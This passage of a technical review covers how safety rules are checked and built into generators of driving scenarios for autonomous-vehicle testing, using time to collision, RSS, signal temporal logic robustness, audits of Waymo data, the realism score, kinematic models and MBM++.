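$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2g}.$$

It assumes that the car in front holds its speed and that the driver behind brakes at once.

Time to collision and required braking can rank the same two situations differently. In the Waymo cut-in that Alhuraish and colleagues replayed, the gap shrank to 5.0 metres at a closing speed of 4.4 m/s. Time to collision was only 1.1 seconds, but braking at 1.9 m/s² would have been enough. A car 45 metres behind another and closing at 15 m/s has 3 seconds left but needs to brake harder, at 2.5 m/s². If both drivers take 0.6 seconds to react, the cut-in needs harder braking than the faster approach, 4.1 m/s² compared with 3.1, because the short gap shrinks by more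 than half before braking starts. A rule should therefore use the measure that matches its purpose and specify the reaction time.

None of these measures covers a car in front that suddenly brakes. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, does. Its safe following distance is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\tau)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

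or zero if that comes out negative. The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The front car may brake as hard as $b_f$. The rear driver needs a reaction time $\tau$, might still be accelerating at $a$ during it, and then brakes at no less than $b_r$.

The safe distance depends heavily on how hard the rule assumes the rear car can brake. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 25 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car can also brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 30 metres. If the rule assumes it can brake at only 4 m/s², the distance is 72 metres. Two testers could therefore both report that they applied RSS and disagree about most of the traffic on a motorway. Zeng and colleagues use a simplified version with a minimum safe distance of 2 metres. They subtract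 the safe distance from the measured gap, so a positive result means that the follower is far enough back.

### Rules about time

Signal temporal logic (STL) combines such measurements with statements about when they have to hold. Its smallest building block compares a measured quantity $\mu$ with a constant, as in "gap > 5 m". Larger rules join these blocks with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators that cover an interval of time:

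- $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("always") means that $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now.
- $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ ("eventually") means that $\varphi$ holds at some moment in that interval.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ ("until") means that $\psi$ comes true in that interval and $\varphi$ holds up to then.

The operators can be nested inside each other. In one scenario of Zeng and colleagues, the car in front has to satisfy

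$$\mathbf{F}_{[0.8,2]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,1]}\,(\text{acceleration} < -3.5\ \text{m/s}^2).$$

A rule in signal temporal logic (STL) can state that a full second of braking harder than 3.5 m/s² begins at some moment between 0.8 and 2 seconds. One reason for choosing STL was that linear temporal logic, an older formalism, has no intervals in seconds. A related logic, STREL, adds relations in space. Each rule is also labeled with the road user whose motion it may change.

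Besides a pass or fail, every STL formula yields a number called robustness, written $\rho$. It is positive when the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative when the trajectory breaks it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\mu > c,\,t) &= \mu(t) - c\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\,t) &= -\rho(\varphi,\,t)\\
\rho(\varphi\wedge\psi,\,t) &= \min\{\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\}\\
\rho(\varphi\vee\psi,\,t) &= \max\{\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\}\\
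\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) &= \min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')\\
\rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) &= \max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}\rho(\varphi,t')
\end{aligned}$$

For the 18-metre gap, the rule $\mathbf{G}_{[0,3]}(\text{gap} > 5\ \text{m})$ requires the gap to exceed 5 metres for 3 seconds. Checked once a second, the margins are 13, 8, 3 and −2 metres (last column of the table). "Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness is −2 metres and the rule fails. It would still fail if every measured gap were wrong by 1.9 metres.

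Robustness is hard to interpret when a rule mixes units. Suppose one trajectory clears a gap limit by 0.5 metres and a braking limit by 0.4 m/s². The minimum is 0.4, but that doesn't make braking the tighter margin, because metres and m/s² can't be compared directly. Zeng and colleagues divide each margin by a typical size for its quantity. With typical sizes of 10 metres and 2 m/s², the margins become 0.05 and 0.2, so the gap is now the tighter margin. The division never changes a pass into a fail, but it does change which margin an optimiser works on first.

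An "always" rule over an empty interval is automatically true. For example, if a vehicle leaves the recording after two seconds, a rule about its gap from the third second onwards passes because there is nothing to check. A monitor should therefore report separately whether the vehicles a rule mentions were present.

### A minimum that an optimiser can use

A monitor needs only the sign of the robustness, but a program that edits trajectories also needs a gradient, which gives the direction to move them. The exact minimum has a gradient almost everywhere, but that gradient depends only on the worst moment. In the example, it would reflect that the gap at 3 seconds is too small but contain no information about the gap at 2 seconds. Once the optimiser has repaired the worst moment, another becomes the worst, and the gradient then depends only on that one. If the optimiser moves positions directly,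 it shifts single points, which produces impossible speeds.

The usual remedy is a smooth minimum of the margins $v_1,\dots,v_n$, built from a logarithm of a sum of exponentials ("log-sum-exp"):

$$\widetilde{\min}(v_1,\dots,v_n) = -\zeta\,\log\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-v_j/\zeta}.$$

The scale $\zeta$ sets how strongly the other moments count. With $\zeta = 1$ and the four margins of the example,

$$-\log\left(e^{-13} + e^{-8} + e^{-3} + e^{2}\right) \approx -2.007.$$

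This is slightly below the true value of −2. The smooth value never exceeds the true one, because the sum contains the term for the smallest margin plus other positive terms. Its logarithm is therefore at least what that term alone would give, and the minus sign turns this into a lower bound. If the smooth value is zero or more, the exact robustness must be too, and Zeng and colleagues count that as satisfying the rule.

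A trajectory can obey the rule and still have negative smooth robustness, because the smooth value can fall short of the true one by as much as $\zeta\log n$. Suppose a car follows at a steady 8 metres, which leaves a margin of 3 metres. Three seconds at ten steps a second gives 31 values, so with $\zeta = 1$ the smooth robustness is 3 − 3.4 = −0.4, and an optimiser would keep editing the trajectory even though it already obeys the rule.

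A smaller scale fixes that but concentrates the gradient on the worst moment again. At $\zeta = 1$, that moment gets 99.3% of the gradient in the four-value example. At $\zeta = 5$, it gets 64% and the moment before it gets 24%, but the smooth robustness drops to −4.2. Zeng and colleagues use $\zeta = 0.1$, on margins already divided by their typical sizes, and use the exact formula for the final verdict.

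"Eventually" needs a smooth maximum, but the textbook formula, log-sum-exp, overestimates the maximum and can score a broken rule as satisfied. Suppose a rule could come true at either of two moments and misses by 0.5 at both. Log-sum-exp gives −0.5 + log 2, or about +0.19, even though the rule is broken. Zeng and colleagues instead average the margins with weights that favour the largest. An average can't exceed the largest value, so it gives −0.5 here. The smooth score also remains a lower bound on the exact one when rules nest one operator inside another, provided any "not" has first been moved inwards to the individual comparisons.

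### Choosing thresholds on recorded traffic

Some thresholds come from regulation, such as the braking of 6 m/s² in UN Regulation 157, but whoever writes the rules has to choose the rest. Zeng and colleagues chose theirs by trying values on the scenes they had. They later varied only two, so the effect of changing the others is unknown. Their program does reject speed and acceleration thresholds outside the range that the simulated vehicles can reach, which catches rules that no trajectory could satisfy.

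A rule is worth testing on recorded traffic before a tester applies it to generated traffic. Real vehicles produced the recorded trajectories, so each violation comes from a faulty map, a tracking error, a driver who broke the rule, or a badly written rule. Three audits of Waymo's recordings show how much the result depends on the check. They appear in Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* by Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), and in *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025).

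| Audit of Waymo recordings | Road users in a collision | Scenes with a collision | Road users off the road | Scenes with one off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse | 4.2% | not given | 16.3% | not given |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.56% | 5.2% | 1.59% | 14.4% |
| *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* | 0.22% | 7.5% | 0% | 0% |

Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, because the data set records ordinary driving. The audits cover different sets of road users. Cornelisse included those that the data set marks for prediction, while Wang and colleagues included only moving ones, because detection noise often makes parked vehicles overlap in the data.

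Map errors probably explain many of the off-road cases. Wang and colleagues count a vehicle as off the road if any corner of its rectangle crosses the road edge, so a car close to the kerb can fail if the map places that edge 20 centimetres too far in. Benchmark organisers can also get such checks wrong. Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* notes that Waymo improved its collision and off-road computation after the 2023 competition, but the competition's final results still use the older version.

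Acceleration is less reliable than position, because the program calculates it by differencing positions twice. At ten steps a second, an error of 5 centimetres in a single position produces a false acceleration of 10 m/s². On nuPlan, another public data set of recorded driving, *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* found that only 81% of recorded scenes passed its test of physically possible motion, compared with 89% of scenes from an unconstrained generator called Nexus. Real cars always obey physics, so the generator probably scored higher because its output is smoother than that of a tracking system. Zhang and colleagues point out that Waymo's trajectories also come from perception and tracking software on the moving car, with further processing afterwards, so they are estimates too.

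Generated motion has its own jitter. If the decelerations in five successive steps are 0.3, 0.1, 3.1, 0.2 and 0.4 m/s², a rule that counts any deceleration above 2 m/s² as braking is satisfied, with a robustness of +1.1. Zeng and colleagues ran into this problem with samples from a diffusion model, and now require the deceleration to last 0.4 seconds, or four steps. Both four-step runs in this example have a minimum of 0.1, so the robustness is −1.9 and the monitor correctly detects no braking.

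Ignoring brief violations would be a mistake for collisions, because a real contact can be very short. At a relative speed of 30 m/s, a car and a pedestrian move 6 metres relative to each other in 0.2 seconds, which is the step length in one conversion of nuPlan. Their footprints overlap for only about 5 of those metres, so the car can pass through the pedestrian between two steps. To catch this, a monitor needs to fill in positions between the steps.

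Recorded driving breaks some rules because real drivers don't always follow them. Wang and colleagues count a traffic-light violation when a vehicle runs a red light or stays stopped at a green light for its direction. Under this definition, 20.7% of the recorded scenes contain a violation. Many of these may be normal behaviour, since drivers need a moment to set off and some wait for pedestrians or a blocked exit. A tester could allow a few seconds' delay or drop the green-light half of the rule.

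### When the generator outputs video

Some generators, called world models, produce camera images or lidar points instead of coordinates. Waymo, Wayve and NVIDIA have all described such models for driving. Software can't apply a rule about gaps directly to an image. It first has to detect the vehicles in each frame, track them across frames, estimate their distances and place them on a map.

Each of these steps adds error, especially to speeds. In the earlier example, the gap shrinks from 18 metres to 13 in one second. If the distance estimates are accurate to within 5%, the measured closing speed could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 6.6 m/s. The true time to collision at 13 metres is 2.6 seconds, but the program could report anything from 1.9 to 4.0, so a rule that requires at least 2 seconds could pass or fail depending on the noise. A generated car may also fade out or change shape, and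 if the tracker loses it, any "always" rule about that car passes by default.

*LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2024) deals with the same recovery problem in real traffic videos. Its program estimates how pixels move between frames and groups this movement into road users, each with a position and velocity in the image. For each frame, it predicts the motion by averaging the frames before and after. Frames that differ clearly from the prediction, because someone brakes or changes lane, go to a model that reads images and text. That model describes the scene in words, then writes a program that recreates it in a simulator. This recovers who did what, but the distances in the simulator are reconstructed, so a gap rule that holds there may not hold in the video.

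Safety rules are much easier to check if the world model keeps coordinates alongside its images. *Apollo World* (2026) describes a system that produces the states and motion of road users together with matching camera views, so a monitor can check the states directly. After training with rewards, the system's collision rate fell from 1.51% to 0.60%. To check that the images agree with the states, a tester could run an object detector on the images and compare the detected positions with the stored ones, which is simpler than recovering the whole scene from images alone.

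### Auditing an unconstrained generator

Once the checks behave sensibly on recordings, a tester can apply them to a generator that has no safety rules built in. Wang and colleagues did this for several models trained on Waymo's data. Each received one second of recorded traffic and continued it for eight. These are the shares of scenes in which at least one moving road user broke the rule:

| Source of the traffic | Collision | Off the road | Traffic light |
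|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 5.2% | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| GUMP | 36.3% | 26.9% | 32.7% |
| SMART | 15.1% | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| CAT-K | 15.7% | 19.5% | 36.5% |

SMART did best in Liang's comparison with SUMO, and CAT-K is a similar model with extra training on its own simulated traffic. The check finds someone off the road in a fifth of SMART's scenes, but most of that rate also appears in the recordings (first row), so it may come from the map or the check. SMART's collision rate is nearly three times the recorded one, and that excess is harder to attribute to the data.

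Collision rates from different papers are rarely comparable. Under Waymo's evaluation code, which also counts stationary road users, 5.5% of SMART's road users collide, 12.5% leave the road and 3.9% run a red light. Liang's figure of 0.0035 for SMART over 60 seconds must be based on a different count, perhaps of single time steps.

Wang and colleagues also had CAT-K continue 15,000 scenes 32 times each, and labelled every half-second of each vehicle's motion for violations of six rules. About 13% of these half-second segments broke at least one rule. In the larger part of the data, collisions made up 38% of the faulty segments, stopping for no visible reason 27%, traffic-light violations 15% and leaving the road 12%. The rest were jitter and driving the wrong way. A monitor that checked only for collisions and road departures would have missed about half of the faults.

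Nexus does worse on nuPlan, where only 32% of its scenes are free of collisions, road departures and impossible motion, compared with 72% of the recordings. Newer models have improved without explicit rules. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a collision figure of 8.1% on nuPlan, compared with 23.9% for the next-best method.

### How the Waymo score counts recorded violations

Developers usually compare these models by a single realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge ("sim agents" are simulated road users). A model has to continue each scene in 32 different ways. The score is based on an estimate of how likely the recorded traffic would be under the model (*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, 2023).

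Waymo lists ten features, among them speed, distance to the nearest object, collision, leaving the road and, since 2025, running a red light. For each feature, a program builds a histogram from the 32 continuations and uses it to look up the likelihood of the recorded value. The score is a weighted average of these likelihoods. *TerraZero* (2026) gives the weights as 0.20 for motion, 0.45 for interaction and 0.35 for the map. According to Cornelisse, collisions and road departures together make up half of the total.

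Scores from different years aren't directly comparable. *RLFTSim* (2026) rescores all models with the 2025 weights, but has to assume a perfect red-light score because earlier editions didn't measure it. *AutoWorld* reports the highest score in its comparison among models trained only to imitate recordings, 0.7865.

The collision feature records whether each road user collides in each continuation. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) defines a collision as a signed distance below zero. Suppose a car collides in $k$ of the 32 continuations. If the recorded car didn't collide, the likelihood of the recording is roughly $1 - k/32$, which is highest when the simulated car never collides. If a tracking error makes the recorded car overlap its neighbour, the likelihood is roughly $k/32$, so training rewards the model for making that car collide every time.

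Cornelisse tested this by submitting copies of the recordings to the scoring program. On scenes without any violations, perfect copies scored 0.82. Adding one collision to each of the 32 copies lowered the score to 0.57, a loss of 0.25, which is the whole weight of the collision feature. Adding a collision at every time step of a single copy barely changed the score, because only one copy in 32 was affected and a copy counts the same however many collisions it contains. The timing of a collision doesn't affect the score either.

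Cornelisse then copied the recordings of 5,000 ordinary scenes exactly, but set every collision and off-road flag to "no". This imaginary driver moves like the recorded people and never collides or leaves the road, yet it scored only 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard at the time.

Trained models show a similar pattern. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers by having them practise against each other rather than imitate people. Across 10,000 new scenes, the combined rate of collisions and leaving the road was below 0.8%. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares SMART with drivers trained by self-play. SMART collided more often but scored 0.755, compared with 0.68 for plain self-play and 0.725 for self-play with some human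 data. Recorded errors can't explain all of that gap, since the plain self-play drivers also had unusual speeds and accelerations.

Wang and colleagues describe a scene in which the worse driving gets the higher realism score. A recorded car slows down, probably for something outside the view of Waymo's sensors, and disappears from the recording after about four seconds. CAT-K reproduces the slowdown and stops the car in the middle of an empty road, while a corrected version of the model drives on. CAT-K scores 0.61 for this scene and the corrected version scores 0.51. Across the whole test, the correction cut the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%, but the realism score fell from 0.765 to 0.719.

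The score still penalises real faults, because most recorded road users neither crash nor leave the road. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) presents a model that scored 0.7145 on the official test, and attributes its gap to the leading models mainly to collisions and road departures, which build up as small errors accumulate over eight seconds. A model can therefore score low because it crashes too often or because it crashes less often than the faulty recordings, and a tester needs the separate violation rates to tell which.

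Cornelisse proposes treating collisions and road departures as hard limits for ordinary traffic and measuring realism separately. The checks would need fixing first, because Wang and colleagues' off-road rule would reject 14.4% of the recorded scenes if applied as a hard limit.

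## Building rules into the model and its training

Developers can prevent many faults, such as a car that jumps sideways or drives along the pavement, by building rules into the generator. A monitor can detect these faults, but only after the generator has produced a useless scenario. Physical limits are the easiest rules to build in, because they apply to every vehicle at every moment, whatever the purpose of the test.

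### Letting a vehicle model produce the motion

If a network outputs positions directly, nothing stops it from placing a car 3 metres to the left a tenth of a second later. The usual remedy is to have the network output controls, meaning what the driver does, and to compute the motion from them with a few fixed equations. The traffic simulator *WorldOcc* (2026) uses

$$\dot x = v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta = \omega,\qquad \dot v = \alpha,$$

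where $\theta$ is the heading and $v$ the speed. The controls are the acceleration $\alpha$ and the yaw rate $\omega$, which is how fast the heading turns. A car can then move only in the direction it faces. *WorldOcc* also limits speed, acceleration, braking and yaw rate separately for each class of road user, and it never lets the speed fall below zero, so a braking car stops instead of reversing.

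This makes trajectories much easier to edit. To move an attacker 2 metres forward, a program can add 1 m/s² to its acceleration for two seconds, and the positions in between stay consistent.

In *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions*, Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 240 hours of driving to predict where nearby cars would be up to six seconds later. When a network predicted positions without constraints, 26.0% of its trajectories were impossible for a real car. Predicting the heading as well reduced this only to 20.7%. Their own network predicts acceleration and steering angle, clips them to 8 m/s² and 45°, and passes them through a model of a two-axle vehicle. None of its trajectories were impossible. Feasible trajectories can still be inaccurate, though. A method that drew only straight lines at constant speed also produced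 no impossible trajectories, but its average error after six seconds was 5.8 metres, compared with 4.3 for the unconstrained network.

Limiting each control separately still allows some impossible motion. With the equations above, a stationary car can spin on the spot. At 20 m/s, a yaw rate of 0.5 radians per second produces a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², which is more than most tyres can provide, although the same yaw rate is harmless at 10 m/s. Steering limits have the same weakness. A car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and its wheels at 45° follows a circle of about 2.8 metres radius, which at 20 m/s would require a sideways acceleration of about 140 m/s². The model allows this turn because it assumes that the wheels never slip. A yaw-rate limit that depends on speed fixes both problems. The rate can be at most $v/R_{\min}$ to respect the car's minimum turning radius, and at most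 $a_{\text{lat}}/v$ to stay within tyre grip.

Several current generators generate controls instead of trajectories. *DRIFT* (2026) applies diffusion to the sequence of controls. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative of flow matching to turn noise into accelerations and yaw rates in one pass through the network. Such models need recorded controls to learn from, but data sets contain tracked positions, and accelerations calculated from those are unreliable. Cui and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only the resulting positions with the recording. The vehicle equations are differentiable, so training can pass the position error back to the controls. Li and colleagues compare both controls and positions. Comparing positions matters in any case, because a constant acceleration error of just 0.2 m/s² puts a car 6.4 metres out of place after eight seconds.

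None of this keeps a car on the road or away from other cars. When Li and colleagues steer selected cars towards others, they add a separate term for the map because the danger objective alone can produce collisions by making cars drive off the road.

### Trees and causal graphs

A developer can also build in rules about how the objects in a scene relate to each other. In the early 2020s, Ding and colleagues, who also wrote the survey, tried a tree-shaped autoencoder, which arranges a scene as a hierarchy. For example, the road might be at the top, then its lanes, then the vehicles in each lane. Every object is a node with properties that a written rule can refer to, such as position and heading.

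The rules are written in first-order logic, which can express statements about every object of a kind, such as "for every two vehicles in the same lane, they do not overlap". The tree shows which pairs to check. Ten vehicles form 45 pairs, but if they are split three, three and four across three lanes, only 12 pairs share a lane. A program turns each broken rule into a loss and adjusts the latent vector to reduce that loss. The tester can change a rule without retraining the decoder, as long as the tree already contains the objects and properties the new rule mentions.

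A tree describes starting positions better than motion, because a car that changes lanes has to move to another branch, and at a junction most of the important relations are between branches.

Causal graphs deal with motion more directly. Take again the lorry $L$ that slows for a merging car $M$, and the driver $A$ behind it who changes lanes. A generator that follows the graph draws the motion of $M$ first, then $L$, then $A$:

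$$p(x_M)\;p(x_L \mid x_M)\;p(x_A \mid x_L).$$

If the tester makes $M$ merge later, the lorry brakes later and $A$ responds to that. A model without the graph might reverse cause and effect, so that the lorry slows because somebody behind it is about to change lanes. But somebody has to draw the graph for each kind of situation. In many merges both drivers respond to each other, so the arrows have to run from each driver at one time step to the other driver at the next. Newer models still use the idea. Li and colleagues, for example, mention CCDiff, a diffusion model that encodes causal interactions.

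### Penalties and rewards during training

For rules about collisions and road edges, the obvious approach is to add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rule}}.$$

The first term measures how badly the model fits the recordings, the second measures how badly its output breaks the rule, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. *DRIFT* has a rule-breaking term that grows when a vehicle leaves the permitted part of the map or moves between lanes that don't connect.

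A penalty used directly as a training loss has to change smoothly with the trajectory. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, point out that collision and off-road rates don't. If two cars pass 30 centimetres apart, moving one of them a centimetre closer leaves the collision count at zero, so the gradient is zero. A developer can instead use a smooth quantity such as the signed distance between the cars, or use reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each finished run.

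In a simple version of reinforcement learning, the model continues the same scene four times, and the program subtracts the average of the other three scores from each run's score. If one run ends in a collision and scores −1 while the others score 0, the crashed run ends up with −1 and each of the others with +1/3. Training then makes the moves in the crashed run less likely and the moves in the other runs slightly more likely.

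*RLFTSim* compares several rewards on SMART, the model that did well in the comparison with SUMO, and adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model. These are the results for about 8,800 Waymo scenes:

| Reward in the extra training | Collisions | Off the road | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SMART) | 5.67% | 15.14% | 0.7769 |
| No collisions, no road departures | 4.51% | 13.95% | 0.7769 |
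| Realism score | 4.53% | 14.71% | 0.7818 |

The safety reward cut collisions by a fifth, and the realism reward cut them by almost exactly as much. Collisions and road departures make up half of Waymo's realism score, which helps explain the similar results. On the full set of 44,097 scenes, the model with the safety reward was slightly less realistic than the original (0.7786 compared with 0.7804), and the difference was statistically significant in a paired test.

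The off-road rate hardly changed. Inaccurate maps may be part of the reason, since Cornelisse's audit found a similar rate in the recordings of real driving. Where the map misplaces the road edge, an off-road penalty trains the model to avoid parts of the road that real drivers use.

Reward training can also make a model forget what it learned from recordings. Pei and colleagues therefore trained their model on recordings for 16 epochs (passes through the data), then with the reward, then on recordings for another 16. Their reward was the realism score, and the model ranked first on Waymo's 2025 leaderboard at the time, with a score of 0.7858. With a safety reward, the final training on recordings could bring back some of the violations that the reward had removed, so the developer should measure violations again afterward.

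Adding a second rule can weaken the first. Saeidi Mobarakeh, Khamidehi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Soft Driving Constraints from Vectorized Scene Embeddings while Imitating Expert Trajectories*, worked on a planner for the automated vehicle itself, not on a scenario generator, but the mechanism carries over. The planner proposes $N$ trajectories and picks trajectory $\tau_i$ with probability

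$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{c(\tau_i)\,e^{r(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} c(\tau_j)\,e^{r(\tau_j)}}.$$

The score $r$ measures how closely a trajectory resembles an expert's driving, and $c$, between 0 and 1, is a network's estimate of how well the trajectory obeys the rules. Suppose a trajectory that leads to a collision has $e^r = 3$ and $c = 0.1$, while a safe one has $e^r = 1$ and $c = 0.9$. Weighting by $c$ lowers the probability that the planner picks the dangerous trajectory from 75% to 25%.

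Training $c$ on collisions reduced the collision rate from 29.6% to 22.9% on InD, a data set of intersections. Adding a rule against leaving the map eliminated the remaining road departures, but the collision rate rose slightly to 23.1%. A third rule, against standing still unnecessarily, improved progress towards the destination but raised the collision rate to 24.6%. On a second data set, of motorway congestion, the third rule lowered the collision rate from 32.6% to 27.1%. A developer who adds a rule therefore has to measure compliance with all the earlier ones again.

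In a scenario generator, a collision penalty should also leave out the attacker, or training will suppress the close cut-ins that the test needs.

### Correcting unsafe actions and letting some crashes through

A developer can add a second network to correct the first one's unsafe actions, rather than training one network to be both realistic and safe. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with NeuralNDE, a traffic simulator intended to match the real crash rate at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Simulated vehicles controlled by a network trained only on recordings crashed far too often, because the recordings contained too few dangerous moments to learn from.

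At each 0.4-second step, a behaviour network predicts what every vehicle will do next. If the prediction contains no crash, the simulator carries it out. If it contains a crash, a module called the conflict critic lets the crash happen with a small probability. Otherwise, a safety mapping network changes the vehicles' actions to avoid it.

The safety mapping network was trained to imitate a simple physical rule. When two vehicles are about to collide, the rule applies a repulsive force between them, keeping only the part along each vehicle's heading. Yan and colleagues trained the network on the rule's responses to many random situations, then kept it fixed while training the behaviour network. Because the safety mapping network is differentiable, the two networks could run together during training, and the behaviour network could be trained mainly to model how drivers interact. Removing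 the safety mapping network raised the crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

The probability of accepting a crash comes from a calibration in two steps. The first matches the overall crash rate. Suppose the critic accepts 1% of predicted crashes and the simulation has four times as many crashes as the real roundabout. The next attempt uses a quarter of that probability, 0.25%, and the process repeats until the rates agree. The second step matches the types of crash:

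$$p_a(j) = p_{ua}\,\frac{c(j)}{p(j)},$$

where $p_{ua}$ is the probability from the first step, $c(j)$ is the real share of crash type $j$ and $p(j)$ is its simulated share. If rear-end collisions make up 60% of simulated crashes but only 30% of real ones, their acceptance probability falls to 0.125%.

Over about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE produced $1.25 \times 10^{-4}$ crashes per kilometre, compared with $1.21 \times 10^{-4}$ in reality. The calibration targeted the real crash rate and crash types, so a close match on either mostly shows that the calibration worked. Crash severity and the distances between vehicles in near misses also resembled the real data, and these are better evidence of realism because the calibration didn't target them.

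This design suits a tester who wants to estimate how often a vehicle would crash in ordinary traffic. It is slow for finding weaknesses, because a crash rate of $1.25 \times 10^{-4}$ per kilometre means one crash every 8,000 kilometres. It also needs good local crash records, and Yan and colleagues had five years of police reports. They warn that people may drive differently around an automated vehicle.

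Another weakness is that NeuralNDE corrects late, because it looks only one step ahead. A car moving at 10 m/s, 1 metre behind a stationary one, would cover 4 metres in the next step. To stop it short of the other car, the correction has to cut its average speed over that step by at least 7.5 m/s, which a monitor would measure as braking at nearly 19 m/s². The published metrics wouldn't show this braking because they cover speeds and distances but not accelerations.

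### MBM++: adding rules to a finished diffusion model

A team that already has a good diffusion model may prefer not to retrain it for every rule. *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MBM++, a method that keeps the original network frozen and trains a small module beside it.

The rule has to be a differentiable loss $\ell(x)$ that is zero when trajectory $x$ obeys the rule and positive otherwise. For a rule about staying on the road, the loss could be how far the car's corners extend past the edge of the road. Robustness from signal temporal logic could also supply a loss, such as $\max(0, -\tilde\rho)$, where $\tilde\rho$ is the smooth robustness, although this would also penalise some trajectories that only just obey the rule.

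During sampling, a diffusion model works on a noisy trajectory $x_k$. If the noise is typically 10 metres, a car that belongs in the middle of its lane may appear in a field, and the gradient of the off-road loss at $x_k$ mostly reflects the noise. MBM, the predecessor of MBM++, computed the gradient at $x_k$. MBM++ first runs the frozen network to estimate the finished trajectory, then computes the gradient at this denoised estimate. If the estimate puts the car half a metre over the road edge, the gradient is useful for moving it back onto the road.

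Write the frozen network as an input layer $E$ followed by the remaining layers $F$, so that the denoised estimate is $F(E(x_k))$. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss at that estimate, MBM++ computes

$$\hat x = F\bigl(E(x_k) + E_\phi(g)\bigr) - \gamma_k\, g.$$

The small network $E_\phi$ feeds the gradient into the frozen network, and the last term also uses the gradient to push the result directly towards obeying the rule. The weight $\gamma_k$ is close to zero while the noise is strong and grows as the noise disappears. Every sampling step needs two passes through the large network, one to get the denoised estimate and one to use the gradient.

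Ordinary diffusion training on recorded trajectories updates only $E_\phi$, with no extra penalty for breaking the rule. Because the push in the last term is present during training, $E_\phi$ learns to help the frozen network produce realistic traffic despite that push. Guidance applies a similar push only during sampling and has no trained part that could compensate for it.

Liang and colleagues first tested this on ten balls bouncing in a box. The base models learned from 100,000 simulated examples. The rules were that balls must not overlap or leave the box. The likelihood score is a lower bound on how probable the true motion is under the model, so higher (less negative) scores are better.

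| Method | Overlapping balls | Outside the box | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no rules | 38.12% | 6.29% | −21.7 |
| Diffusion with guidance | 0.00% | 0.00% | −27.1 |
| Diffusion with MBM | 2.86% | 1.91% | −22.2 |
| Diffusion with MBM++ | 0.01% | 0.03% | −22.8 |
| Flow matching, no rules | 29.17% | 3.80% | −37.3 |
| Flow matching with guidance | 1.03% | 0.19% | −52.9 |
| Flow matching with MBM++ | 2.35% | 0.44% | −37.7 |

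With diffusion, guidance removed every violation but lowered the likelihood score by 5.4, while MBM++ removed nearly all of them and lowered the score by only 1.1. With flow matching, MBM++ left about twice as many violations as guidance, but guidance distorted the motion far more. The better choice depends on how much a tester cares about avoiding violations compared with keeping the motion realistic.

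The traffic test used INTERACTION, a dataset of recorded driving at busy junctions and merges. The base model was DJINN, a diffusion model that generates the motion of all vehicles together. It received one second of traffic and predicted the next three seconds. The percentages are shares of predicted trajectories.

| Location | Off the road: DJINN | with guidance | with MBM++ | Collisions: DJINN | with guidance | with MBM++ |
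|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, Germany | 8.12% | 0.29% | 0.44% | 0.39% | 0.32% | 0.27% |
| Roundabout, Germany | 22.03% | 1.78% | 2.49% | 1.48% | 1.62% | 1.57% |
| Intersection, US | 1.25% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 1.24% | 1.13% | 0.92% |
| Roundabout, US | 8.50% | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.10% | 1.13% | 1.12% |

Both methods nearly eliminate off-road driving at the merge, with guidance doing slightly better. MBM++ has fewer collisions and stays closer to the recorded motion, but the advantage is small. Its average position error, taking the best of six samples, is 18.0 centimetres, compared with 19.5 for guidance.

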